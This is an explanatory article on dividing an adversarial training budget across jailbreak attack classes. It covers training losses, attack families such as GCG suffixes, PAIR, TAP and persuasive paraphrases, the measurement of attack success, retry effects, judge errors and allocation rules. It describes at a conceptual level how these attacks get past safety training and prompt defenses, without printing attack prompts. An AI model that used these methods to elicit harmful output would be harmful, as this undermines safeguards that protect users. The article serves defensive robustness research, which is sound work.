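# Allocating a fixed adversarial training budget across attack classes

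## Adversarial training, attack classes and the budget

In adversarial training, a developer looks for inputs that make a machine-learning model fail, then trains the model on them to make it robust. For a language model, these inputs are usually jailbreaks, prompts that draw a harmful answer from a model that would refuse the same request put plainly. Jailbreaks work in several ways, and some kinds take far more resources to produce than others. A developer who can produce only a limited number of adversarial examples therefore has to decide how to divide them among the kinds.

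### The inner and the outer step

The method took its standard form in work on image classifiers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one optimization problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $(x,y)$ for an input and its correct label drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse. The attacker may add any change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\mathcal{S}$. The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the permitted change that raises the loss most for a given input. The outer minimization is the training, which adjusts $\theta$ until the loss stays small even after that change.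 In practice the trainer alternates between the two, running a few gradient steps on the input and then taking an ordinary training step on the altered input. If the value of the whole expression is close to zero, practically no change in $\mathcal{S}$ makes the model predict the wrong label, but changes outside $\mathcal{S}$ still might.

For images, $\mathcal{S}$ is typically a set of changes too small for a person to notice. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) point out in *HarmBench*, a benchmark that tests 18 attack methods on 33 language models, that an attacker of a language model may instead send any text that elicits the harmful output. Training therefore has to restrict what the model will say, while for images it makes the model's response smoother around each input. For text, the inner step searches for a prompt that makes one chosen harmful answer more probable, whereas an image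 attack only has to make the correct answer less probable.

### The loss for language models

Mazeika and colleagues also introduced the three-part loss that most later work has adapted. In the form now common, for an attacked prompt $\hat{x}$, a harmful answer $\hat{y}$ and a safe answer $y_s$, it reads

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\log P_\theta(\hat{y}\mid\hat{x})}_{\text{away}}\;\underbrace{-\log P_\theta(y_s\mid\hat{x})}_{\text{toward}}\;\underbrace{-\log P_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)}_{\text{utility}}$$

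with each term averaged over its own data. Minimizing the away term lowers the probability of the harmful answer, and minimizing the toward term raises that of the safe one, often a fixed refusal. The pair $(x_u, y_u)$ comes from a set of ordinary conversations. Without this utility term the model can find a degenerate solution, which is to refuse everything.

The exact form of the loss matters. Mazeika and colleagues wrote the away term as $-\log(1-P_\theta(\hat{y}\mid\hat{x}))$. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, tried that version and could not find a model that was both robust and useful. The version above has no lower bound, so they added cut-offs that nearly switch off a term once it is low enough. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, removed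 the cut-offs and found that robustness improved. They also replaced the utility term with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's output probabilities on harmless prompts have moved from the original model's.

A utility term also does not guarantee usefulness. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the model trained by Mazeika and colleagues refused the request "Tell me a story" but complied when the same request began with "Could you please". The harmful training requests were mostly blunt commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse requests phrased that way. Such over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is a drawback of adversarial training that attack success rates do not measure.

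### Training in embedding space

The inner step takes most of the compute. Mazeika and colleagues trained against greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that appends a string of tokens to a request and keeps altering it to make the harmful answer more likely. Producing one such prompt against a 7-billion-parameter model took 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. To avoid starting afresh each time, their training method, R2D2, keeps a pool of 180 prompts. It improves eight of them by five search steps before each training update and resets a fifth of the pool every 50 updates.

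Xhonneux and colleagues proposed continuous adversarial training (CAT), which needs less computation. A language model first converts each token of its input into a vector of numbers, called its embedding. CAT leaves the text unchanged and shifts these vectors, each by at most a distance $\epsilon$, in whatever direction makes the harmful answer more probable. Ten gradient steps are enough because the search runs through a continuous space and doesn't have to compare discrete tokens. By their count, an R2D2 example requires about 128.5 times as many passes through the model as a CAT example. The shifted vectors generally don't correspond to any text that someone could type, but the training still helped against real prompts, though unevenly across attacks.

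CAT keeps the three-part loss. A second method from the same work, continuous adversarial preference optimization (CAPO), does not use the ordinary conversations. For both the safe and the harmful answer, it takes the logarithm of the new model's probability under attack divided by the original model's probability without an attack. The difference $h$ between the two logarithms measures how far training has shifted the model toward the safe answer. CAPO penalizes $(h - 1/2\beta)^2$, where the developer sets $\beta$. Training therefore aims for a fixed amount of shift, which ties the model to its original behaviour.

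### The attack classes

An attack class is a family of attacks that work in a similar way. Six recur in the experiments on language models.

| Attack class | How the input comes about | Does it adapt to the target model? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | The harmful request itself, with no disguise | No |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Users' templates, often role-play, with the request inserted | No |
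| Persuasive paraphrases (PAP) | A language model rewrites the request using a strategy of persuasion | No |
| Automated search over prompts (PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN) | A program revises whole prompts over many rounds and builds on what works | Yes |
| Optimized suffixes (GCG) | A gradient-guided search picks tokens to append to the request | Yes, using the model's weights |
| Embedding-space perturbations | Gradient steps shift the input vectors; no text results | Yes, using the model's weights |

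PAIR and TAP both use a language model to attack the target, with PAIR following a single line of revisions and TAP a branching tree. AutoDAN starts from human-written jailbreaks and generates variants with a genetic algorithm. Attacks like these are still in use. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used TAP and PAP against Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and success differed by attack family.

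The classes matter because a model that resists one class of attack may not resist the others. Every model that Mazeika and colleagues tested was weak against at least one attack, though no attack worked on all of them.

The boundaries between classes are partly a matter of choice, however. *MixAT* (Dékány et al., 2025) separates attacks that rephrase the whole prompt from attacks that alter tokens, so PAP is grouped with PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN but not with GCG. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks (Xu, Hu et al., 2026), sorts attacks into seven types by dominant mechanism. It groups AutoDAN with GCG because both exploit the probabilities inside the target model, puts PAP with human-written templates, and places PAIR and TAP in a third group. Hu and colleagues separate prompts that exploit the quirks of a single model, such as GCG suffixes, from natural rewordings that tend to work on many models,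 such as putting a request in the past tense. Some training examples fall into more than one class wherever the boundaries are drawn. Dékány and colleagues train on persuasive paraphrases whose embeddings they then perturb, so each example belongs to two of the classes in the table.

Where the class boundaries are drawn affects training. With 6,000 examples and the six classes above, an equal split gives automated search 1,000. Counting PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN as separate classes makes eight classes with 750 examples each, so automated search receives 2,250 even though the attacks are the same. The boundaries can also change which class looks worst, because a merged class's success rate is an average over its members and can be low even if one member is very successful. Any rule that treats classes equally, or prioritises the worst of them, therefore depends on the judgement used to define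 the classes.

### Three separate decisions

Let there be $K$ attack classes, numbered $k = 1$ to $K$. The developer collects $n_k$ examples of class $k$, and $N = n_1 + \dots + n_K$ is the total. Write $\hat{x}_{k,i}$ for the $i$-th example of class $k$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ for the away and toward terms together. Leaving the utility term aside, training then minimizes

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k\,\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta;\hat{x}_{k,i})$$

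where the class weights $q_k$ are non-negative and sum to one. Setting $q_k = n_k/N$ gives the plain mean over all examples, the usual default. The expression contains three things that a developer can change, and discussions of "more training on class $k$" often run them together.

One is the number of examples, $n_k$, which determines how much of a class's variety the model sees. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining weakness of current methods largely to limited variety in the training examples. In their account, training makes the model robust to prompts close to those it has seen, and a simple translation or change of tense is enough to move a prompt outside that range.

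Another is the weight, $q_k$. Doubling the number of examples under the plain mean and doubling the weight on the existing ones both make a class count for more in the loss, but only adding examples shows the model anything new. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) changes only the weighting. It keeps the data, attacks and training budget of earlier methods and replaces the plain mean with a rule that gives harder examples more weight. This rule weights examples individually, whereas a class weight applies to every example in a class. Sampling ratios also act as weights. Dékány and colleagues draw paraphrased requests for half of their training batches on average and plain requests for the rest, which sets how much paraphrases count but not how many different ones there are.

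The last is the compute used to make each $\hat{x}_{k,i}$ strong, which determines how thoroughly the trainer solves the inner maximization. Xhonneux and colleagues compared different attack strengths on Gemma, a model with 2 billion parameters. Training with CAPO but without any attack did not improve robustness. A single attack step improved it about as much as ten steps did, with a slightly greater loss of usefulness. So some attack strength is necessary, but at least in embedding space, the returns to more of it can diminish quickly. It is less clear whether the same holds for text attacks, since a suffix search may need hundreds of steps to find anything that works.

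### Examples and money

A budget counted in examples fixes $N$. A budget counted in money or compute fixes $\sum_k c_k n_k$ instead, where $c_k$ is the money or compute needed for one example of class $k$. The two are equivalent only if $c_k is the same for every class. At 20 minutes each, 1,000 GCG suffixes take about 333 hours on one A100, while embedding-space perturbations add only a few passes through the model during training. Among text attacks, Xu and colleagues measured about 13,800 tokens per PAP attack and 74,200 per PAIR attack against Llama-3-8B, a small open model. A PAIR attack therefore uses about five times as many tokens as a PAP attack, but takes only about twice as long (112 seconds against 48), so the relative expense of the classes depends on which resource the developer is short of. The cost of a whole training run can change just as sharply, as Dékány and colleagues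 found when they added a small share of GCG examples to their mix.

The budget needed per example is not fixed either. If only successful attacks are worth training on, each usable example requires the budget for one attempt divided by the success rate, which training is meant to lower. In tests by Xu and colleagues, PAP succeeded on 39% of requests against Llama-3-8B and 10% against OpenAI's o1-mini. With the same budget per attempt, a success against o1-mini would require about four times as much. Selecting the best examples also uses more of the budget. Hu and colleagues sampled 1,000 candidate prompts for each harmful behaviour and kept the best 16, so a training set of 1,600 examples required some 100,000 candidates. The number of examples can also be ambiguous. R2D2 holds only 180 prompts at a time, but over the 500 updates reported by Mazeika and colleagues, the model trains on 4,000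 successively refined versions of them.

Automation makes attacks easier to produce, but finding strong ones can still take a lot of compute. *PIPETTE* (2026), a study of prompt injection (attacks hidden in material that a model reads while working), describes pairing automated attackers with adversarial training as common practice in industry, because writing attacks by hand does not scale. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) still identifies the search for strong prompts as the step that limits efficiency. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI trained an attacking model with as much compute as some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs and used it to harden GPT-5.6. The reason they give is that models quickly overfit to the attack patterns in a limited data set. A developer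 with such an attacker can train on far more examples, but still has to decide which attack classes to target.

### The allocation problem

Let $p_k$ be the attack success rate for class $k$ after training, which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack of that class gets a harmful answer. The average success rate is $\sum_k q_k p_k$, where $q_k$ is now how often the developer expects class $k$ to occur in use, which may differ from the class's weight in the training loss. The worst-class success rate is $\max_k p_k$.

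Each $p_k$ depends in principle on the whole list $n_1, \dots, n_K$, because training on paraphrases may also lower the success of automated search, or may leave suffixes unaffected. Estimating $K$ separate curves, each giving $p_k$ as a function of $n_k$ alone, may therefore not be enough to divide the budget. With $N$ fixed, a developer has to decide whether to reduce the average or the maximum $p_k$, which division of the examples does that best, and whether to weight some examples more heavily than others once they have been obtained.

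## Average, worst-class and at-least-one success

Average and worst-class success can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Which one a developer should minimize depends on how attackers choose their methods. At-least-one success covers attackers who try every method, and is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of the tested attacks succeeds.

### The attacker behind each measure

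Average success, $\sum_k q_k p_k$, is the chance that an attack drawn at random from the expected traffic succeeds. It fits attackers whose mix of methods is fixed, such as people who copy whatever template is in circulation and give up when it fails. Multiplying it by the number of attacks expected in a month gives the expected number of harmful answers. This estimate is no longer accurate if attackers switch classes after the model changes, because the weights $q_k$ then change too.

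Worst-class success, $\max_k p_k$, fits an attacker who knows the model's weakest class and uses only that one. Such an attacker may need little skill, since one person can find the weakness and post it for everyone else.

At-least-one success, written $u$ here, fits an attacker who runs every available attack on a request and needs only one to work. *MixAT* calls this attacker a meta-adversary and uses $u$ as a proxy for general robustness.

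Published work often uses the same name for all of these measures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity under the same threat model, meaning the same assumptions about what attackers want and can do. In one published comparison they discuss, an attack that varies the model's sampling settings reached 89% and GCG reached 31%. The first attack was counted as successful on a request if any of 392 responses was harmful, while GCG got a single response per request. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per response produces at least one harmful response 98% of the time.

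### Bounds on at-least-one success

Suppose the developer tests $R$ requests, and let $S_k$ be the set of requests for which class $k$ succeeds. Then $p_k = |S_k|/R$ and $u = |S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_K|/R$, and

$$\max_k p_k \;\le\; u \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_k p_k\Big).$$

The lower bound holds because the union contains every $S_k$, including the largest. The sum of the set sizes gives an upper bound because it counts every request in the union at least once, and more than once if several classes break it. The union also can't contain more than the $R$ requests tested.

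At-least-one success, $u$, equals the highest class success rate when the class with that rate breaks every request that any other class breaks. It equals the sum of the class rates when no request is broken by more than one class. If successes are independent across classes, $u$ is $1 - \prod_k (1-p_k)$, which lies between the maximum and the sum. Class rates alone therefore do not determine $u$, and a developer who wants to calculate it has to keep the results for each request.

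### Two models compared

Take two models tested against three equally common attack classes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success by class | 10%, 10%, 10% | 1%, 1%, 22% |
| Average success | 10% | 8% |
| Worst-class success | 10% | 22% |
| At-least-one success, if the same requests fall to every attack | 10% | 22% |
| At-least-one success, if successes are independent | 27.1% | 23.6% |
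| At-least-one success, if no request falls to two classes | 30% | 24% |

Model B is better by the average, and model A is better by the maximum. By at-least-one success, B is better if the attack classes succeed independently, and A is better if their successes overlap completely. Nearly all of this change comes from A's rate, because its three equal classes may break the same tenth of the requests or three different tenths. Overlap hardly affects B's rate, because one class accounts for almost all of the successful attacks.

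Real results tend to fall between independence and complete overlap. In *MixAT*'s tests of a Llama-3-8B model trained in embedding space, for instance, the strongest attack succeeded on 70% of requests, and at least one attack succeeded on 82.5%. If the attacks had succeeded independently of each other, the second figure would have been about 90%.

The average and maximum also disagree in practice. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and a version with extra safety training by reinforcement learning. After this training, PAIR's success within ten queries fell from 98% to 75% and that of human-written templates fell from 86% to 83%, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. With equal weights, average success rose from 73% to 75%, so by this measure the training achieved nothing or did slight damage. Worst-class success fell from 98%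 to 83%, which looks like a clear improvement.

### The case for each objective

The argument for the average is that every harmful answer counts, whichever class produced it. The maximum doesn't reflect progress outside the weakest class, and a developer who minimizes it can make the model much more vulnerable to the other classes. Changing model B's rates from 1, 1 and 22% to 21, 21 and 21% would lower the maximum by one point while raising the average from 8% to 21%. If most attackers don't adapt, that change would do far more harm than good.

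The argument for the maximum is that the traffic weights are guesses and attackers move to a known weakness. Suppose a share $s$ of attackers switches to the weakest class and the rest keep their fixed mix. Model B's success rate is then $8 + 14s$ percent and A's stays at 10 percent, so A is better once more than one attacker in seven switches. The developer can use the maximum without forecasting the mix. Group DRO, a training method that minimizes the loss of the worst group, is based on the same reasoning.

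*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes the security version of this argument. If a model is robust in the worst case within a threat model, no attack allowed by that model can break it, including attacks invented later. Testing cannot guarantee this, because an attack may fail only because its search was too weak. Against Llama-3-8B with a filter for unnatural text, the paper's own attack succeeded on 88% of requests with 100 search steps and 99.3% with up to 500. The highest attack success rate across a handful of tested classes is a much weaker measure than the true worst case, and a developer who reports it should expect a better attack to exceed it.

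The case for at-least-one success is strongest when a single answer is enough to do the damage. Someone who wants dangerous instructions needs them only once, and can use a script to run every public attack on the request. The measure also doesn't depend on how attacks are grouped into classes. Merging PAIR and TAP into one class changes the average and may change the maximum, but it doesn't change which requests at least one attack breaks.

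It is an awkward training target, though. If PAIR and TAP break the same requests, a developer who eliminates PAIR's successes will see no change in $u$ until TAP fails as well. Adding attacks can also raise $u$ but never lower it, so a rate measured with seven attacks is not comparable with one measured with twelve.

### Weighting by harm

All three measures treat every success as equally harmful. A developer can instead assign class $k$ a harm weight $h_k$ and minimize $\sum_k q_k h_k p_k$ or $\max_k h_k p_k$. For at-least-one success, the developer can score each request by the most harmful answer that any attack obtained.

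One reason to give attack classes different weights is that some attacks degrade the model's answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Jailbreak Tax* using questions with checkable answers. They made models refuse mathematics or biology questions, through instructions or further training, then broke the refusals with eight kinds of jailbreak and marked the answers. In another version, they reworded school mathematics problems to mention bombs and similar things, so that a model's ordinary safety training would make it refuse. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy lost when an attack succeeds. Supplying many example dialogues in the prompt reduced accuracy only slightly, but methods that rewrite the request, such as PAIR and TAP, reduced it by up to 92% on mathematics, even where success rates were similar.

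Suppose $h_k$ is one minus the tax, and attacks in the third class reduce the answer's accuracy by 60% while the others don't reduce it at all. Model B's harm-weighted maximum becomes $0.4 \times 22 = 8.8\%$, below A's 10%, so B now has both the lower average and the lower maximum. If answers from the third class are instead more than 1.5 times as harmful as the rest, A has the lower average as well. The taxes were measured on mathematics, which is only a stand-in for dangerous tasks, so they are better evidence that the weights differ than of what the weights should be.

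Harm also depends on what the attacker asks for. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the computation needed to break half of the requests varied about fivefold across request categories for the safety-trained Qwen model, with harassment requiring more than cybercrime. They recommend that future evaluations weight successes by severity and by how much the attacker gains. A single weight per attack class would ignore these differences between requests, so a developer with severity data should weight each combination of request and attack class.

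### Attackers who retry

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $m$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^m.$$

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) note in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. A single refusal can therefore be very weak evidence that a model is safe. In an example from *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026), the model's most likely response to a prompt is a safe refusal, but harmful responses have a combined probability of 28%. Ten random samples would include at least one harmful response 96% of the time.

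Retries widen the gap between models A and B on both the average and the maximum, but the average favours B and the maximum favours A. With ten independent attempts per request, every attack class reaches 65% success against A. Against B, the two strong classes reach 10% and the weak one reaches 92%. The average is therefore 65% for A and 37% for B, while the maximum is 65% for A and 92% for B. At a hundred attempts, the maximum is practically 100% for both models and no longer helps to choose between them, while the average still favours B.

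The formula assumes that all requests are equally hard to break, but they aren't. If an attack class always succeeds on a tenth of the requests and never on the others, its success rate is 10% however often the attacker retries. In general, let $\theta$ be the chance of success per attempt on a given request. The success rate after $m$ attempts is the mean of $1-(1-\theta)^m$ over requests. Because this expression is concave in $\theta$, the mean is never higher than the value the formula gives for the average $\theta$.

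Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of this spread when they sampled Llama 2 at different temperatures, which control how random the output is. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate of at least one success in 49 responses rose steadily with temperature. At higher temperatures, more requests had a small chance of success instead of practically none, and a small chance adds up over repeated tries.

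In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) measured the effect of allowing ten attempts. They compared a fixed set of 300 harmful prompts with an attacking model that rewrites its prompt after each failure. The defenses add instructions and checks without retraining the model. Spotlighting marks the user's text as data, a self-reminder tells the model to decline harmful requests, and a layered defense combines both with a step where the model reviews its own answer.

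| Defense | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed prompts | Qwen2.5-7B, ten attempts | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed prompts | Llama-3.1-8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Llama, the fixed prompts showed no clear difference between spotlighting and the self-reminder, but with ten attempts, spotlighting was about twice as easy to beat. On Qwen, most of the rise in attack success came from repeated attempts rather than from learning from the replies. In a sample of 100 requests under the layered defense, the fixed prompts succeeded on 11, an attacker that never saw the replies succeeded on 41, and one that read them succeeded on 48.

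The increases are large but smaller than they would be if attempts were independent. With a 9.7% success rate per attempt, ten independent attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success. The attacker reached 45%, as expected if some requests are much harder than others. Attacks also tended to succeed on the same requests under different defenses. On Qwen, 73% of the requests broken under spotlighting were also broken under the self-reminder, compared with the 60% expected if the two outcomes were independent.

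To predict success over many more attempts, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that $\theta$ varies across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from zero to one, with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For large $m$, success is then approximately

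$$1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,m^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The parameter $\alpha$ describes how many requests have a chance close to zero, and it controls how fast the remaining failures disappear. A class with low success on one attempt can therefore overtake another class later. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to letters and capitals started below a trained suffix generator, passed it by 15 attempts, and stood at 93% against 75% after 1,000.

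Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the results at 1,000, and were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. Applying the simple formula to each request's observed rate was off by 12 points, largely because it treats any request with no success in 100 attempts as permanently safe. Biroli (2026) disputes the exact curve in *Escaping Alignment*. His model assumes a log-normal spread of difficulty instead of a beta distribution, so the exponent drifts slowly as attempts increase instead of staying fixed at $\alpha$. Under either model, a developer choosing an objective with persistent attackers in mind should compare classes at a realistic number of attempts, because the worst class on one attempt may not be the worst on a hundred.

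### What an attack costs the attacker

An attacker with a fixed budget can make more attempts in some classes than in others. Let $a_k$ be the attacker's cost per attempt in class $k$, as distinct from the developer's cost $c_k$ of producing a training example. A budget $b$ gives the attacker $m_k = b/a_k$ attempts in class $k$, so the relevant maximum is over the classes' success rates at $m_k$ attempts each.

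Suppose an attempt in the third class costs ten times as much as one in the others, and the attacker can pay for one expensive attempt or ten cheap ones. If attempts are independent, ten cheap ones produce at least one success 65% of the time against model A and 10% of the time against model B. The attacker does better against B with a single expensive attempt, which succeeds 22% of the time. Model B is therefore far safer than A under these costs, although its highest success rate in any class was worse than A's when all attempts cost the same.

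Ehghaghi and colleagues built an evaluation on this idea. They count the floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) used by the target model, any attacking model and the model that judges the answers. They plot success against computation and report how much computation an attacker needs to succeed on half of the requests. For the final version of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, GCG needed about 504 trillion operations per request and human-written templates about 26 trillion. GCG needed 20 times as much computation on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as on the 0.5-billion-parameter version, while templates needed 2.8 times as much.

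Their argument for this measure comes from classical security, where engineers rate a system by the effort needed to break it. A defender can deter attackers without stopping every attack if attacks take enough effort. By that standard, the safety training of Qwen3-4B achieved little. Template attacks needed the least compute to break half of the requests, and that amount rose only from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion operations.

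However, computation doesn't fully measure an attacker's effort, because a prompt that someone has already found and published takes almost no effort to reuse. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that GCG suffixes built on a 0.5-billion-parameter model worked on 15% of requests against an 8-billion-parameter one, with a fraction of the computation needed to attack the larger model directly. Developers should therefore check how well the prompts from computation-heavy attack classes transfer between models before giving those classes less weight.

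### A cap on over-refusal

A model that refuses everything has zero attack success on all three measures. One remedy is to cap the share of harmless requests a model may refuse at $r$ and minimize the chosen measure among models that meet this cap.

The results of Bayoumi and colleagues show how such a cap changes which defense is best. They measured false refusals on 250 harmless prompts worded to resemble harmful ones, which provoke more refusals than ordinary traffic would. Undefended Qwen refused 9.6% of them, compared with 10.8% with the self-reminder, 12.4% with spotlighting and 19.6% with the layered defense. Without a cap, the layered defense is best, with 45% attack success after ten attempts. A cap of 15% rules it out and makes spotlighting the best option, at 56.7% attack success, while a cap of 11% leaves only the self-reminder, at 60.3%. The stronger defenses also reduced attack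 success by less for each additional point of false refusal. Measured against undefended Qwen, the self-reminder cut attack success by 11.7 points per extra point of false refusal, while spotlighting cut it by 6.3 and the layered defense by only 2.9.

A cap on false refusals can especially limit worst-class training. If the weakest class consists of prompts that read like ordinary writing, lowering its attack success may use up the whole allowance, leaving none for other classes. It is hard to predict which classes will have this effect, so the developer has to measure false refusals for each candidate mix. In *MixAT*, adding a small share of GCG examples lowered compliance with harmless prompts from 74% to 56% on Zephyr-7B but raised it from 40% to 48% on Llama-3-8B.

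### Errors in the measured maximum

Worst-class success is harder to estimate than the average, because the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be one that chance has inflated. Consider seven attack classes that each have a true success rate of 10%, tested on 40 requests each. The standard error of one estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{40}} \approx 0.047,$$

or 4.7 percentage points. The largest of seven independent, normally distributed estimates lies on average 1.35 standard errors above the true value. The measured maximum is therefore about 16% when the truth is 10%, an error of roughly 6 points. The average of the seven estimates has no such bias, and its standard error is only 1.8 points.

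These are realistic numbers, since *MixAT* reports seven attack columns on 40 requests. Its attacks all use the same requests, so their errors are probably correlated and the bias somewhat smaller. A reported rate of zero doesn't establish immunity, because a class with a true success rate of 7% would still produce no successes in 40 requests about one time in twenty.

The bias also puts models with similar rates across classes at a disadvantage. With 40 requests per class, model A's measured maximum would average about 14%, because any of its three classes can have the highest measured rate by chance. Model B's would stay near 22%, since its weak class almost always has the highest measured rate. The measured gap between the models would be a third smaller than the real one. A developer who then directed the next batch of training examples at A's apparent worst class would be responding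 to noise.

Testing more requests reduces the bias, but slowly. With 300 requests per class, it is still about 2.3 points in the seven-class example. Evaluators can also pick the worst class using half of the requests and estimate its rate on the other half. This gives an unbiased estimate for the class picked, although that class may not be the true worst.

Sending more requests does not correct errors by the judge, the program or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. If a judge recognizes a share $t$ of true successes and wrongly flags a share $f$ of failures, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate for a class with true success rate $p_k$ is $t p_k + f(1-p_k)$. If $t$ is 90% and every class has a true rate of 10%, a class where the judge wrongly flags 2% of failures measures 10.8%, and one where it wrongly flags 10% measures 18%. The class that measures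 worst is then the one where the judge wrongly flags the most failures, even though all classes have the same true rate.

*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) reports that widely used judging methods based on GPT-4 overstate attack success by 27% on average. Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of attack classes also changes with the judge, which would not happen if the overstatement were uniform. When they translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, a judge that only looks for refusal phrases counted 96% as successes, the highest rate of eight attacks. The rate was 2.7%, the lowest of the eight, when a language model also assessed how specific and convincing the answers were. Many of the responses had only translated the request back into English.

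At-least-one success multiplies such errors, because a single false alarm marks a request as broken. With seven attacks and an independent 2% false-alarm rate for each, a model that never gives a harmful answer would have an at-least-one success rate of about 13%. Nguyen and colleagues recommend validating the whole procedure, including the step that picks one response out of many, because a judge that is accurate on single responses can still be inaccurate on the best of a hundred.

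## How many examples to give each class

The best way to divide the budget depends on whether the developer wants to minimize the average attack success rate across classes or the highest rate in any one class. If the developer knows how each class's rate falls as examples of that class are added, a short calculation gives the best division for either objective.

### Two allocation rules

Suppose that after training on $n_k$ examples of class $k$, attacks of that class still succeed at the rate

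$$p_k = a_k\, n_k^{-b}.$$

The constant $a_k$ is larger for classes that are harder to resist, and the exponent $b$ controls how quickly the attack success rate falls as examples are added. With $b = 0.5$, halving a class's success rate takes four times as many examples. The formula applies only once $n_k$ is large enough to bring the rate below where it was before training. It also leaves out carry-over, the effect that training on one class has on the others.

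Let $\pi_k$ be the frequency with which the developer expects class $k$ in use, $c_k$ the cost of one example and $B$ the whole budget. Average success is then $\sum_k \pi_k a_k n_k^{-b}$. One more example of class $k$ lowers it by about $b\,\pi_k a_k n_k^{-(b+1)}$ and costs $c_k$. At the best division, every class offers the same reduction per unit of cost, since otherwise the developer could gain by moving money to the class with the higher return. Setting these returns equal and solving for $n_k$ gives the average rule:

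$$n_k \propto \left(\frac{\pi_k a_k}{c_k}\right)^{1/(b+1)}.$$

For worst-class success, moving money from any other class to the worst one lowers the maximum until all the rates are equal. If $t$ is the common rate, then $a_k n_k^{-b} = t$, which gives the worst-class rule:

$$n_k \propto a_k^{1/b}.$$

Neither frequency nor cost affects these proportions. Costs only determine the total number of examples the budget allows, and therefore the lowest achievable $t$, which is $t = \big(\sum_k c_k a_k^{1/b}/B\big)^b$.

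Take two equally common and equally expensive classes with $b = 0.5$, $a_1 = 1$, $a_2 = 2$ and 1,000 examples to divide.

| Division | Examples (class 1, class 2) | Class 1 success | Class 2 success | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 500, 500 | 4.5% | 8.9% | 6.7% |
| Average rule | 387, 613 | 5.1% | 8.1% | 6.6% |
| Worst-class rule | 200, 800 | 7.1% | 7.1% | 7.1% |

The average hardly changes across the three divisions, but the maximum is almost two points lower under the worst-class rule than under the even split. A developer who cares about the average therefore loses little if the division is only roughly right.

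The two rules' allocations differ even more when the classes have unequal costs. If an example costs one unit in class 1 and four in class 2, and the budget is 1,000 units, the average rule allocates 284 examples to class 1 and 179 to class 2, for success rates of 5.9% and 14.9%. The worst-class rule allocates 59 and 235, which brings both rates to 13.0% and spends 94% of the budget on class 2.

### Floors that data cannot remove

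Some attacks in a class may keep working however many examples the developer adds. The learning curve then levels off at a floor $\delta_k$:

$$p_k = \delta_k + a_k\, n_k^{-b}.$$

The cap on over-refusal may keep the measured attack success rate above zero if some harmful prompts closely resemble harmless ones. The judge's false alarms also keep it above zero, because they continue however robust the model becomes.

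A constant floor doesn't change the average rule, because it doesn't affect how much the next example lowers the success rate, but it changes the worst-class rule a lot. If class 2 in the example above has a floor of 10 percentage points, the average rule still gives 387 examples to class 1 and 613 to class 2, leaving success rates of 5.1% and 18.1%. The worst-class rule equalizes the rates at 16.4%, which now takes about 37 examples of class 1 and 963 of class 2. Compared with the average rule, this improves class 2 by 1.6 points and makes class 1 worse by 11.

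With the examples divided that way, one more example would lower the attack success rate by 0.22 points in class 1 but by only about 0.003 in class 2. If class 1 attacks had succeeded on only 15% of requests before training, the worst-class rule would give class 1 no examples, because class 2 attacks would still succeed on more than 16% of requests even if class 2 got all 1,000 examples.

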